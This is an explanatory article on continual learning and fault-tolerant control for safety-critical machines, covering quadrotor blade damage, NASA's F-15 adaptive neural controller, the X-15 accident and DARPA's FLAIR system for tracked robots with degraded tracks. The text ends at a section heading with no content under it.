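# Continual learning for safety-critical systems after hardware faults and shifts

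## Hardware faults, shifts and learning after deployment

Continual learning for safety-critical systems is the study of controllers that keep learning while a machine is in service, where a wrong action can injure people or destroy equipment. Engineers usually design or train a controller for working hardware and then leave it fixed. Deep networks also typically learn from a fixed dataset and stay static after deployment, as Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*. This causes problems when the machine or its surroundings change. If a motor weakens, a sensor freezes or a dry road turns wet, the controller keeps issuing commands that suited the earlier conditions.

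*Early warning signals for loss of control* (Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 flights of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers whose controller steers it by varying their speeds. The researchers clipped the tips of the propeller blades and compared flights with 0%, 10% and 15% blade damage. The drone hovered in some flights and followed a set path in others, with and without wind. At 10% it flew almost exactly as it did with whole blades, so the damage could go unnoticed. At 15% it sometimes lost control in demanding flight. Near 30% it lost control consistently, as the rotor speeds oscillated ever more strongly and the drone climbed away. A similar quadrotor could still hover at 55% with different flight software, which relies less on the sensors that blade vibration disturbs most. The amount of damage a machine can tolerate therefore depends on its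 controller as well as on the broken part.

Feedback explains why the 10% flights looked healthy. The controller corrects errors whatever their cause, so the remaining thrust makes up for the missing piece of blade, but this leaves less margin for further trouble. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, reproduced the effect in a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, where they could scale the force that tips the pole over. With that force at twice its normal strength, the average error in the pole's angle was 0.0028 radians, no worse than with the force halved. At three times the normal strength, the pole fell in 98 of 100 runs. The correlation between successive readings of the actuator signal gave an earlier warning, rising from 0.74 at normal strength to 0.79 at double strength. This warning works only for gradual decline,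 since a part that breaks suddenly leaves no time for a trend, and it does not identify the part at fault.

### Faults and shifts

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its usual condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. A drone with a clipped blade has a fault, but it has failed only if it can no longer fly. A hardware fault is the narrower case of a physical part that no longer works as designed, and its effects depend on where the part is in the system.

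Actuators turn commands into force or motion. *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020) describes three ways an aircraft's control surface can fail. It can lock in place, as on a Lockheed L-1011 near San Diego in 1977. It can float freely after a loss of hydraulic fluid, as on a Boeing 747 in Japan in 1985. It can also move to the end of its travel at full speed, as a rudder did on another 747 over Alaska in 2002, rolling the aircraft sharply.

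A sensor fault corrupts the readings but leaves the rest of the machine intact, so the controller corrects errors that do not exist. For example, an altimeter frozen at 100 metres makes a climbing drone appear to hold its altitude. Structural faults, which control engineers usually call plant faults, change how the body responds to force, as when a robot loses a leg or a wing loses part of its skin. Computing faults occur in the chip that runs the controller, as when a memory cell flips a stored bit.

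Timing matters too. Some faults are abrupt, some develop slowly, and some come and go, such as a loose electrical contact.

A shift is a change in the environment or in the system's dynamics that makes conditions differ from those in training. It can occur without a fault, as when a road ices over. A fault can also cause a shift, as when a robot with a broken leg moves differently under the same commands. Measurements may not show whether a shift comes from a fault. For example, a car that slows too little under braking may have worn brakes or be on a wet road. The right response in the next second could be the same in both cases, but over a week it differs because the road will dry, while worn brakes need repair.

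Ordinary disturbances, such as gusts and sensor noise, are neither faults nor shifts. In *Introduction to Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control*, Blanke, Kinnaert and colleagues (2016) distinguish disturbances from faults by whether a fixed controller can handle them. Disturbances are always present, and filtering and robust design handle them. A fault changes the plant's behaviour so much that the control law has to change too.

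### Detection, diagnosis and tolerance

To detect a fault, a monitoring program compares sensor measurements with the predictions of a model of the healthy machine. The difference, called the residual, stays near zero while the machine is healthy. Detection needs only this model, but diagnosis, which identifies the faulty part, the kind of fault and its size, also needs models of the faults. Even with these models, diagnosis can be inconclusive. Blanke and colleagues explain that two faults may produce the same inputs and outputs over a given period of operation, in which case no algorithm can distinguish them using that data.

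Neither step keeps the machine working. Fault tolerance aims to do that, and engineers pursue it in two ways. A passive scheme uses one fixed controller, designed in advance to survive a list of faults. This makes its performance cautious even when there is no fault, and it offers no assurance about faults missing from the list. An active scheme diagnoses the fault and then changes the controller, which takes time that the machine may not have. *Fault-tolerant Control Systems* (Jiang, 2005) describes two American accidents that spurred this research. In 1977, an elevator on Delta Flight 1080, an L-1011, jammed at 19 degrees up without the pilot's knowledge, but the pilot managed to land by improvising with the remaining controls. In 1979, the pilot of American Airlines Flight 191 had about 15 seconds to react, and the aircraft crashed.

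Every such scheme draws on redundancy, meaning capability that normal operation does not require. Engineers usually provide it by duplicating parts. With three sensors measuring the same quantity, a system can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. Actuators are harder to back up, according to Jiang, because they act on the machine directly. If an aircraft's elevator jams and keeps pushing the nose up, whatever takes over must cancel that push before it can steer. Duplicates also add cost, weight, size and ongoing maintenance. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, also list power consumption as a drawback and note that engineers often cannot fit spare parts to an existing machine.

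Software can sometimes compensate for a fault by using spare capability in the parts already on board. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), researchers stopped one motor of a real quadrotor while it flew a figure of eight at one metre per second. The onboard system detected the failure and reconfigured the control, and the drone strayed at most 0.34 metres from its path. Both this approach and learning can recover from a fault only if some controller exists that can still do the job with the damaged hardware. Training cannot make the remaining actuators produce more force than they are physically capable of.

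The quadrotor's designers had prepared for the loss of a rotor. Learning becomes attractive when nobody has prepared for the fault. Adaptive control, an older, related approach, adjusts a controller's parameters during operation and has a long record of success. According to Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, classical adaptive control requires a known model structure. Newer forms don't, but they have no memory, so they typically have to relearn earlier conditions when those return.

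### Reinforcement learning and continual learning

The plant is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft or a robot. A policy is the learned function that maps what the system senses to what it does. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, usually giving less weight to distant ones. A drone's reward might rise as it gets closer to its intended path and fall with violent motor commands.

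Continual learning means training a system under a sequence of changing conditions, with the aim of adding new skills without losing old ones. Continual reinforcement learning does this using rewards. The best-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier skill caused by training on new conditions. It happens because old and new skills depend on the same weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, and training on new data does nothing to preserve the values the old skills need. Making the weights hard to change prevents forgetting but causes a loss of plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning new things.

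*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports forgetting in all three types of agent tested on computer-controlled physical systems. One type also learned a model of how its environment behaves, which might carry over between conditions. It still forgot, possibly because its policy remained specific to the latest task.

### One variable and one unknown number

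The core of the difficulty fits into a plant with a single variable. Let x be the distance in metres between a cart and its target, and let u be the command to its motor. At each time step k,

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k).

The motor's effectiveness, b, is 1 when the motor works, 0.5 when it has lost half its effect, and −1 when crossed wires make it push the wrong way. The controller, tuned for the healthy motor, is u = −0.8x. Substituting this into the plant gives x(k+1) = (1 − 0.8b)·x(k), so each step multiplies the error by 0.2 for b = 1, by 0.6 for b = 0.5 and by 1.8 for b = −1. If the system starts 10 metres off target, its error in metres changes as follows.

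| Step | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 105 |

The half-strength motor still returns the cart to its target position, but more slowly, much as the quadrotor kept flying with 10% blade damage. The reversed motor pushes the cart away from that position, and stronger corrections from the controller push it away faster.

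Finding b looks easy. It is the change in x divided by the command:

b = (x(k+1) − x(k)) / u(k).

If a cart starts 10 metres from its target, receives a command of −8 and ends 6 metres away, it has moved by −4, so b is −4 divided by −8, or 0.5. One step is enough to identify the fault. Raising the controller's gain from 0.8 to 1.6 then restores the healthy factor of 0.2, provided the motor can carry out the larger commands. At 10 metres, the new gain produces a command of −16. If the motor is limited to commands between −8 and 8, the cart can move only 4 metres in that step, however accurate the estimate of b.

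A gust or a sensor error can add a small amount w to the measured change, which makes the estimate b + w/u. If w is 0.1 and the command u is −8, the estimate is off by about 0.01, which is harmless. When the cart is only 0.1 metres off target, the command is −0.08 and the same gust produces an error of 1.25. The estimate for a half-strength motor could then fall anywhere between −0.75 and 1.75, so even the direction of its push is in doubt. At u = 0 the formula divides by zero and the data contain no information about b. Good control makes this worse, because a controller that holds x near zero also holds u near zero. If the cart is parked exactly on target, crossed wires can't be detected until something moves it.

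More computing power does not help identify a fault when the data contain no information about it. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, give an example with two inputs, where the fault halves the effect of the second. If the second input stays at zero, the healthy and faulty systems produce identical predictions, whatever the first input does. They measure how distinguishable two candidate faults are by the average gap between their predicted outputs, relative to the noise. When the gap is zero, identification is impossible under that sequence of commands. Their remedy is to choose commands that widen the gap, as a driver taps the brakes to check whether they work. In simulations of a two-tank water system and a Mars satellite, such commands identified faults more reliably and sooner than passive observation. However, the method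 compares a list of candidate faults, and Kong and colleagues warn that the standard calculation can give high confidence to a wrong candidate when the true fault is not on the list. They add a statistical test that can reject every candidate.

So a system must act to learn its fault, and acting may be unsafe. In the cart example, suppose that gusts never move the cart more than 0.1 metres in a step and that b lies somewhere between −1 and 1. To tell b = 0.5 from b = 1 with certainty in one step, the command must be larger than 0.4, since for smaller commands the two ranges of possible movement overlap. A command of that size can move the cart a little over half a metre in either direction, because the sign of b is also unknown. This is harmless in the middle of an empty floor, but if the cart is 0.3 metres from a ledge, it could fall. Standing still there is also unsafe if the wind blows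 toward the edge. Work on active diagnosis has long recognised a milder form of this conflict. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) notes that a test signal should typically disturb the system's useful output as little as possible. Near a limit, even a small disturbance may be unsafe, especially when the fault has changed how the plant responds.

### Three demands

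Coursey and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a rover on a long Mars mission. The rover has to adapt because its parts wear and the terrain differs from anything in training. It must not damage itself while adapting, and it should not have to relearn how to drive on terrain it has crossed before. Any method of learning after a fault or a shift can be judged by these three requirements.

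The method should recover performance, judged against both the damaged machine under its old controller and the healthy machine. At half strength, the cart's original controller needs ten steps to bring the error below 1% of its starting size, while the healthy cart needs three. Learning can save at most seven steps, which may not justify much risk. With crossed wires, the old controller never reaches the target, so much more risk may be worth taking.

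The system should also stay within limits while it learns, because a collision during training matters even if the final policy is safe. When one step increases the error from 10 metres to 18, it proves that the cart's wires are crossed, but if there is a wall at 15 metres, the cart has already hit it. The system may break a soft limit and incur a penalty, but it must never break a hard limit.

The learner should also keep skills that it will need again. Suppose it reverses its rule to u = +0.8x to handle the crossed wires, which brings the factor back to 0.2. A technician then repairs the wiring. With b = 1 again, the reversed rule multiplies the error by 1.8 at every step, so the repair makes the cart dangerous. A learner that had kept its original rule could return to it after one informative step. A loose contact might cause the same reversal many times an hour. Some old skills are not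 worth protecting, though. A robot that has permanently lost a leg has little use for its former gait, and preserving it takes up capacity that the network could use to learn to walk on the remaining legs.

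## A NASA F-15 with a jammed tail surface

In 2006, NASA began flying a modified F-15 fighter with a controller that learned in flight while one tail surface was stuck. The programme, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to compensate for damage without diagnosing it first. The learning component was a small neural network that needed no information about what had failed or the positions of the control surfaces, according to Bomben, Smolka and colleagues in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The network had 23 adjustable weights and added its commands to those of a fixed controller, so only a small part of the system could change.

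The jammed surface was the left stabilator, one of the F-15's two horizontal tail surfaces, each of which moves as a whole. Moving both the same way pitches the nose up or down, and moving them in opposite directions helps the aircraft roll. With the left one jammed, pulling the stick moves only the right one, which produces half the intended pitching force and a strong unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that fore-and-aft stick movements produced more roll than pitch.

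NASA simulated the jam with software that held the left stabilator at its position for level flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The pilots had three ways to switch the experiment off. In the 4-degree case, the right stabilator moved 3 degrees further to hold the nose level, and the ailerons, the roll surfaces on the wings, each moved more than 5.5 degrees to stop the aircraft rolling. These corrections left less control travel for manoeuvres.

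### From the stick to the control surfaces

The controller starts with a reference model, which converts the position of the stick into the motion the pilot should get. For roll, the model is

τ·dp/dt = K·s − p,

where s is the sideways stick position and p is the desired roll rate. K sets how much roll rate the pilot gets per inch of stick, and τ sets how quickly it builds up. If the pilot moves the stick and holds it there, p covers 63% of the distance to its new value in τ seconds. The pitch model works in a similar way but behaves like a damped spring, with a frequency and damping that the engineers chose.

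The next step, dynamic inversion, calculates the surface positions that should produce this motion. It uses a simplified model of the aircraft,

dx/dt = A·x + B·u,

where x is the aircraft's motion and u is the positions of its control surfaces. A describes how the present motion affects the next moment's motion, and B describes the effect of the surfaces. Solving for u gives

u = B⁻¹(U − A·x),

where U is the commanded acceleration. (B⁻¹ is a pseudo-inverse, because the aircraft has more surfaces than axes of rotation.) B describes a healthy aircraft, so after the jam the calculation still relies on the left stabilator for half the pitching force. The cart had the same problem when its controller assumed the wrong b.

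Error feedback makes up for part of the mismatch. If e is the difference between the desired and measured rotation rates, the feedback command is

F = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt.

The baseline controller responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Its response to the accumulated error gradually rebalances the aircraft after a jam, even without learning. According to Bomben and colleagues, this made the controller so robust that they struggled to tell how much the network contributed.

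The network then adds its own command,

N = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + …,

a weighted sum of inputs h such as the angle of attack, the tracking error and the commands in the other axes. U combines the acceleration from the reference model with F and N. Networks of this type, called sigma-pi networks, normally multiply inputs together as well, but the engineers left those products out to keep the number of weights small. Learning therefore amounted to changing the controller's gains and adding links between pitch, roll and yaw.

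### The learning rule

Each weight W changed according to

dW/dt = −G·(Z·h + L·|Z|·W).

The learning signal Z is another weighted sum of the error, its accumulated value and its rate of change. The product Z·h makes a weight change fastest when the error is large and the weight's input is active. The minus sign makes the network's command come to oppose the error. G sets the speed of learning. The last term pulls the weight back towards zero, more strongly when the weight or the error is large.

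Suppose the aircraft rolls whenever the pilot pulls the stick back. The roll error and the pitch command then keep occurring together, so the roll network's weight on the pitch command grows until the added roll command cancels the unwanted roll. If an input has no consistent relation to the error, the Z·h terms tend to cancel over time and its weight stays near zero.

The rule also limits this growth. If Z and h always have the same sign, it becomes dW/dt = −G·|Z|·(|h| + L·W), and the weight moves towards −|h|/L. This limit varies with the input, which later turned out to matter.

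### Safeguards

The engineers used a dead zone to keep the network from adapting constantly to the small errors of normal flight. They flew a simulated healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres, recorded the errors and set the dead zone at 120% of them. The network ignored any learning signal inside this zone. If the healthy signal had reached 5 units, for example, learning would have begun at 6. The engineers also capped the size of each weight.

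The aircraft needed further protection because the network ran on a single computer, while the main flight controls had four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, considered the worst case to be a fault that sent a large, sustained command to the control surfaces. Monitors in the main flight computers returned control to the conventional system if the aircraft exceeded limits on its motion, but this was too slow. In a simulated pitch-up fault, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, and momentum still carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

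The team therefore added a floating limiter, which places a moving window around the network's command. The command can change at full speed within the window, but the window moves slowly. A command that keeps going in one direction reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the simulated fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. Research on verified backup controllers has since made this kind of handover more formal.

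Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* that only very aggressive pilot inputs triggered the safety disengagements in flight. However, the engineers had tuned the window's speed separately for each type and size of simulated failure, so the safety system partly relied on a diagnosis that the network itself did not need. After real damage, nobody would know which settings to use.

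### What the pilots reported

Two test pilots flew the F-15 in formation with an F-18, deliberately moved out of position and then corrected. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A rating of 7 means the pilot cannot perform the task adequately with tolerable effort. Both gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for fine tracking (holding an exact position). Their fine-tracking ratings with the jam were as follows:

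| Left stabilator | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At level-flight position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At level-flight position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pitch response generally improved. In Pilot A's 2-degree flight, the network sped up the pitch response and cut unwanted roll by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. But in two of the three cases, Pilot B encountered pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

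In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report average fine-tracking ratings of 4 without the network and 5 with it for the jam at the level-flight position. The 5 matches the average of Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's roll rating of 7. Using Pilot B's pitch rating instead would give 3.5, slightly better than the 4 without the network. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive conclusion would need more ratings. The oscillation is better evidence than the average, because the flight data also show an abnormal roll response in the two flights that Pilot B rated 7.

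The pilots also learned to compensate for the jam. Without noticing, they had begun moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Pilot A rated the jam 5 on first meeting it and 3 on a later flight, with the network off both times. Even the healthy aircraft scored 2, so the network had little room to improve the rating. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots, who would face the largest failures without having practised on smaller ones.

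Diagonal stick movements also make learning harder. If pitch and roll commands always arrive together, it is impossible to tell from the data which one causes an error, and several combinations of weights fit equally well. The network's learning can also conflict with the pilot's. Once the network removes the unwanted roll, a pilot who still pushes the stick sideways out of habit creates a new roll error.

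### Why the aircraft oscillated

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. In Pilot B's 2-degree case, most of the abnormal roll response came from a weight that linked roll to the pitch command. Setting that weight to zero made the roll response normal, but brought back the unwanted pitching that the weight had been suppressing. Increasing a weight in the roll network from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 also corrected the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

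Learning never made that change because the dead zone removed all of the roll error, even during the oscillation. Formation flying mostly requires pitch corrections, so the roll errors stayed below a threshold based on more aggressive manoeuvres. The oscillation disrupted precise flying even though it was small enough to be treated as normal for a healthy aircraft.

A smaller dead zone would have exposed a deeper problem, which Burken and colleagues traced to the network's inputs. One input contained the feedback command F, which came from the same tracking error as the learning signal Z, so F and Z usually had the same sign. Even a small error therefore pushed the weight on F in one direction, and increasing that weight acts like raising the feedback gain. The limit of −|h|/L does little to prevent this, because h includes F and grows with the oscillation. The engineers had used large dead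 zones and weight limits to contain the weight's growth.

Signals between the network and the flight computer arrived four to five frames late, or 50 to 63 milliseconds at 80 frames a second, which made the problem worse. When the pilot gave a command, the delay caused a tracking error that no choice of weights could remove. The error raised the weight, and the higher gain eventually caused oscillation. The oscillation produced more error, so the weight grew even faster, and the oscillation could continue after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

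Delay reduces the gain a system can use without becoming unstable. Without delay, for example, the healthy cart is stable for any gain between 0 and 2. If each command uses a position reading four steps old, the equation becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−4), and the gain g must stay below about 0.35. At the original gain of 0.8, a cart that had been waiting 10 metres from its target would be 30 metres past it after five steps. A learning rule that raises the gain to reduce the error would then increase the error.

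The direction of the oscillation also depended on the task. When Pilot B tracked a turning aircraft through a gunsight at 3 g, with the stabilator jammed at its level-flight position, the network worsened oscillation in pitch and slightly reduced it in roll.

### The redesigned network

Burken and colleagues made five changes. First, they replaced F as a network input with the acceleration specified by the reference model. By their analysis, errors from an oscillation would tend to reduce the weight on the new input.

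They also gave each axis a single dead zone. The original design had one for each input, so some weights learned while others received almost no signal. The new roll threshold was an error of 2 degrees per second.

The third change was to the network for yaw, the turning of the nose to the left or right. The old network learned from the rudder command, and the aircraft still slipped sideways during the stabilator failures. The new one learned from the error in the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and its direction of travel through the air.

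Without the correlated input, the network needed a higher G to learn as quickly. A high G is risky in large manoeuvres, so the fourth change reduced it when the inputs were large. For a single input, the formula is

G_reduced = G/(1 + R·h²),

where R is a tuning constant. If R is 1, an input of 3 reduces the learning rate to a tenth.

The fifth change was weight decay. At every frame, the controller multiplied the old weight by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new adjustment. With a factor of 0.999, for example, a weight that received no learning signal would shrink by about 8% a second. Decay removes unneeded weights, but it also erodes useful corrections once the errors fall inside the dead zone. The fixed controller retains the ability to fly a healthy aircraft, but the system doesn't store what the network has learned about a particular jam.

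The engineers compared the versions by rolling the aircraft from one bank angle to another with the stabilator jammed at its level-flight position. The largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the original network, and 7 with the redesigned one. In formation flight, the average fine-tracking rating, where lower is better, was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network, and 3 with the redesigned one. The rating could have improved partly because the pilots had become used to the jam, but the smaller tracking errors support the redesign. The engineers tested all five changes together, so the results do not show how much each one helped.

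### What the proof guaranteed

Both versions had a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. Such a proof defines a quantity that combines the tracking error with the distance of the weights from their ideal values. It then shows that this quantity must fall whenever it exceeds a certain level, so neither part can grow without limit.

A bounded error can still be large, and it may never shrink. An aircraft that rolls 20 degrees left and right indefinitely has a bounded roll error. Proofs that the error is bounded also usually treat the pilot's command as an input from outside the control loop. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the command depends on what the aircraft has just done, so the pilot is part of the loop.

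NASA also tested a different failure, making the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, the extra lag a control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. In the most severe case flown with the original network, learning raised the margin substantially, from 17 to 46 degrees of an oscillation cycle.

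The weights did not settle, however. When the pilot repeated a test that moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, the weights changed again and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the feedback gain kept rising and reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. The learning rule did not measure this margin, so it could respond to a loss of margin only once oscillations began.

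### The X-15 accident

An earlier research aircraft, the rocket-powered X-15, had already shown the danger of automatic gain changes. The third X-15 built had a self-adjusting controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised its gain until the control signal showed signs of instability, then lowered it. Pilots generally rated the aircraft's handling as good as or better than that of the two X-15s with conventional gains.

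On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, electrical arcing in an onboard experiment disturbed the X-15's systems. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin at Mach 5. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, it came out of the spin after three turns and went into an inverted dive. The MH-96 adaptive flight control system then began a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only loss of crew in a flight accident involving an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

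Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. A modern adaptive controller could recover from it, but their model of the MH-96 could not. They concluded that modern methods would have made every X-15 flight safe. That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports, because the accident had many other causes. Barshi and colleagues list experimental equipment that had not undergone environmental testing, unreliable instruments and ground controllers who kept reassuring Adams despite signs of trouble. They also found evidence that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when changing to manual control. Barshi and colleagues do agree that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft.

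Unlike the F-15 network, the MH-96 had a detector meant to lower the gain when oscillation appeared. The MH-96 still had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain.

### Later flight tests

Engineers still use adaptive control. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller chosen for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15. Lockheed Martin (2026) lists flight test evaluation of L1 control, as an add-on to an existing controller, among its research activities. L1 methods filter the adaptive correction so that the controller can learn quickly without sending equally fast commands to the actuators.

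*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* describes what was believed to be the first flight of an automatic controller using online reinforcement learning. The aircraft was in the CS-25 class, the European certification category for large aeroplanes. The controller repeatedly estimates a simple local model of the aircraft, then uses reinforcement learning to choose commands that minimise a long-term cost. The F-15 network had no such model and adjusted its weights directly from the tracking error.

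*Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) describes a pitch controller for a Cessna Citation X that is closer to the F-15 design because it also combines dynamic inversion with an adaptive neural network. The controller adds recursive least squares to the dynamic inversion. This method updates its estimates with each new measurement. If those estimates follow a change in the aircraft quickly enough, the network has less error to correct.

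## Tracked vehicles with slipping or degraded tracks

A tracked robot steers by running its two tracks at different speeds, so if one track slips or its motor weakens, the robot veers when the driver tries to go straight. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used such robots in its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme. The programme develops learning software that helps ground vehicles, ships and robots respond to changes their designers did not predict.

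*MAGICVFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes LINC's 2023 test course at Sandia National Laboratories, where a person drove a robot with a joystick. The course began with a chicane that left about 25 centimetres on each side of the robot, while software slowed the tracks without the driver's knowledge. On a slippery wooden ramp with patches of carpet, the tracks gripped unevenly and the top-heavy robot could tip over. A narrowing corridor and a row of wooden wedges completed the course. Other LINC tests used a sand track and a treadmill that imitated the force pulling a ship towards the bank of a canal.

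Two of the systems tried in LINC, FLAIR and MAGIC, ran on the same type of robot, the GVR-Bot. It accepts only two commands, a forward speed v and a turning rate ω (positive to the left). If the tracks are h metres apart, its controller converts these into track speeds:

left = v − ωh/2, right = v + ωh/2.

A fault multiplies each speed by an effectiveness, d_L or d_R, which is 1 for a healthy track. The robot's actual motion is then

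v′ = (d_L·left + d_R·right)/2, ω′ = (d_R·right − d_L·left)/h.

Suppose the tracks are half a metre apart, the right one runs at 70% of its commanded speed, and the driver asks for 0.5 metres per second straight ahead. The right track moves at only 0.35 metres per second, so the robot turns right at 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second. After two seconds it is 25 centimetres off course and touching the wall of the chicane. To go straight, it needs a command of 0.61 metres per second with a left turn of 0.43 radians per second. A driver could learn to steer this way, but FLAIR and MAGIC compute the correction automatically.

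### FLAIR: learning what each command now does

*Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations* (Allard, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAIR, which sits between the driver and the robot's existing controller and leaves that controller unchanged. FLAIR learns a model of how the robot responds to commands, using only the onboard camera and motion sensor.

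Part of the model is a polynomial for the difference in effectiveness between the tracks:

d(s) = α + βs + γs² + δs³.

An engineer chooses s, usually the robot's heading, in advance. The constant α is enough to model a worn track, but wind affects the robot differently at each heading, so modeling it requires the other terms. The polynomial assumes that only one track is weak at a time. A Gaussian process, which predicts the result of a command from the results of similar past commands, then models effects the polynomial doesn't capture, such as a track that slips only at high speed.

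When the driver sends a command, FLAIR predicts the result of each of 10,201 combinations of speed and turning rate. It sends the controller the combination whose predicted result is closest to what the driver asked for.

Updating the model takes up to 225 milliseconds. Training the Gaussian process takes 67 to 215 milliseconds, and filtering the data and updating the commands take about 12. Recovery typically takes a few seconds because the robot must first drive enough to produce useful data.

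FLAIR keeps at most 1,000 data points and spreads them across different kinds of command, so that a long straight stretch does not displace the few examples of turning. It temporarily excludes readings that disagree strongly with others for similar commands. If the model's predictions differ too much from the measurements, FLAIR deletes all its data and starts again. This prevents an old fault from distorting the response to a new one, but FLAIR has to relearn any fault that returns. It can always go back to healthy driving because the original controller is intact.

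### How much control FLAIR recovered

Allard and colleagues ran 740 trials, about 19 hours of driving, with an automatic driver that followed waypoints. They measured tracking error, the difference between the requested and actual velocities. The table shows the median increase in this error compared with that of the same robot without the simulated faults.

| Course section | No correction | FLAIR | LQR | L1 |
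|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicane, right track at 70% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Chicane, right track alternating between 60% and 80% | 39.3% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 30.3% |
| Slippery ramp, right track at 70% | 29.8% | −0.3% | 15.1% | 22.4% |
| Simulated wind | 40.8% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 33.8% |
| Obstacles, right track at 70% | 36.8% | 16.6% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

Recovered operability is the share of the added error that a method removes. FLAIR removed between 55% and 101%, with a median of 74%. In *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles*, Ntumba reports recovery of "up to 74 per cent", although that figure is the median, and calls it about twice that of the optimal and adaptive methods. By the same measure, the table gives medians of about 49% for LQR and 25% for L1. FLAIR's advantage over LQR is closer to a factor of two in the remaining error, which was 10.3% for FLAIR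 and 20.6% for LQR.

LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is an optimal control method that balances error against control effort. Here it added a fixed fraction of the velocity error to each command, about 0.55 for forward speed with the published settings. This kind of feedback cannot fully remove a constant fault, because the correction shrinks along with the error. For example, if both tracks ran at 70% of the commanded speed, LQR would raise the forward speed only to about 78% of the requested speed. FLAIR can learn the 70% factor and divide the command by it.

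L1 adaptive control, which also appeared in later aircraft research, estimates the disturbance at every step and subtracts it. It sometimes finished a circuit quickly by driving faster than the driver had asked, which is poor behaviour in a narrow passage. The 7.4% reported for L1 on the first chicane may be a misprint, because *Getting Robots Back On Track by Reconstituting Control in Unexpected Situations*, the supplement to the study, gives the same figure for L1's completion time there and reports that L1's tracking error differed clearly from FLAIR's.

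The trials favoured FLAIR because the researchers simulated most of the faults, including the wind, by scaling the track speeds in software, which is the kind of fault FLAIR's polynomial assumes. The ramp and obstacles added real slipping and vibration, but Allard and colleagues say this version is not meant to handle sideways forces that do not act through the tracks. An automatic driver also cannot reproduce the conflict seen in the F-15, where the pilot and the network both compensated for the same fault.

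### Why reinforcement learning failed on the robot

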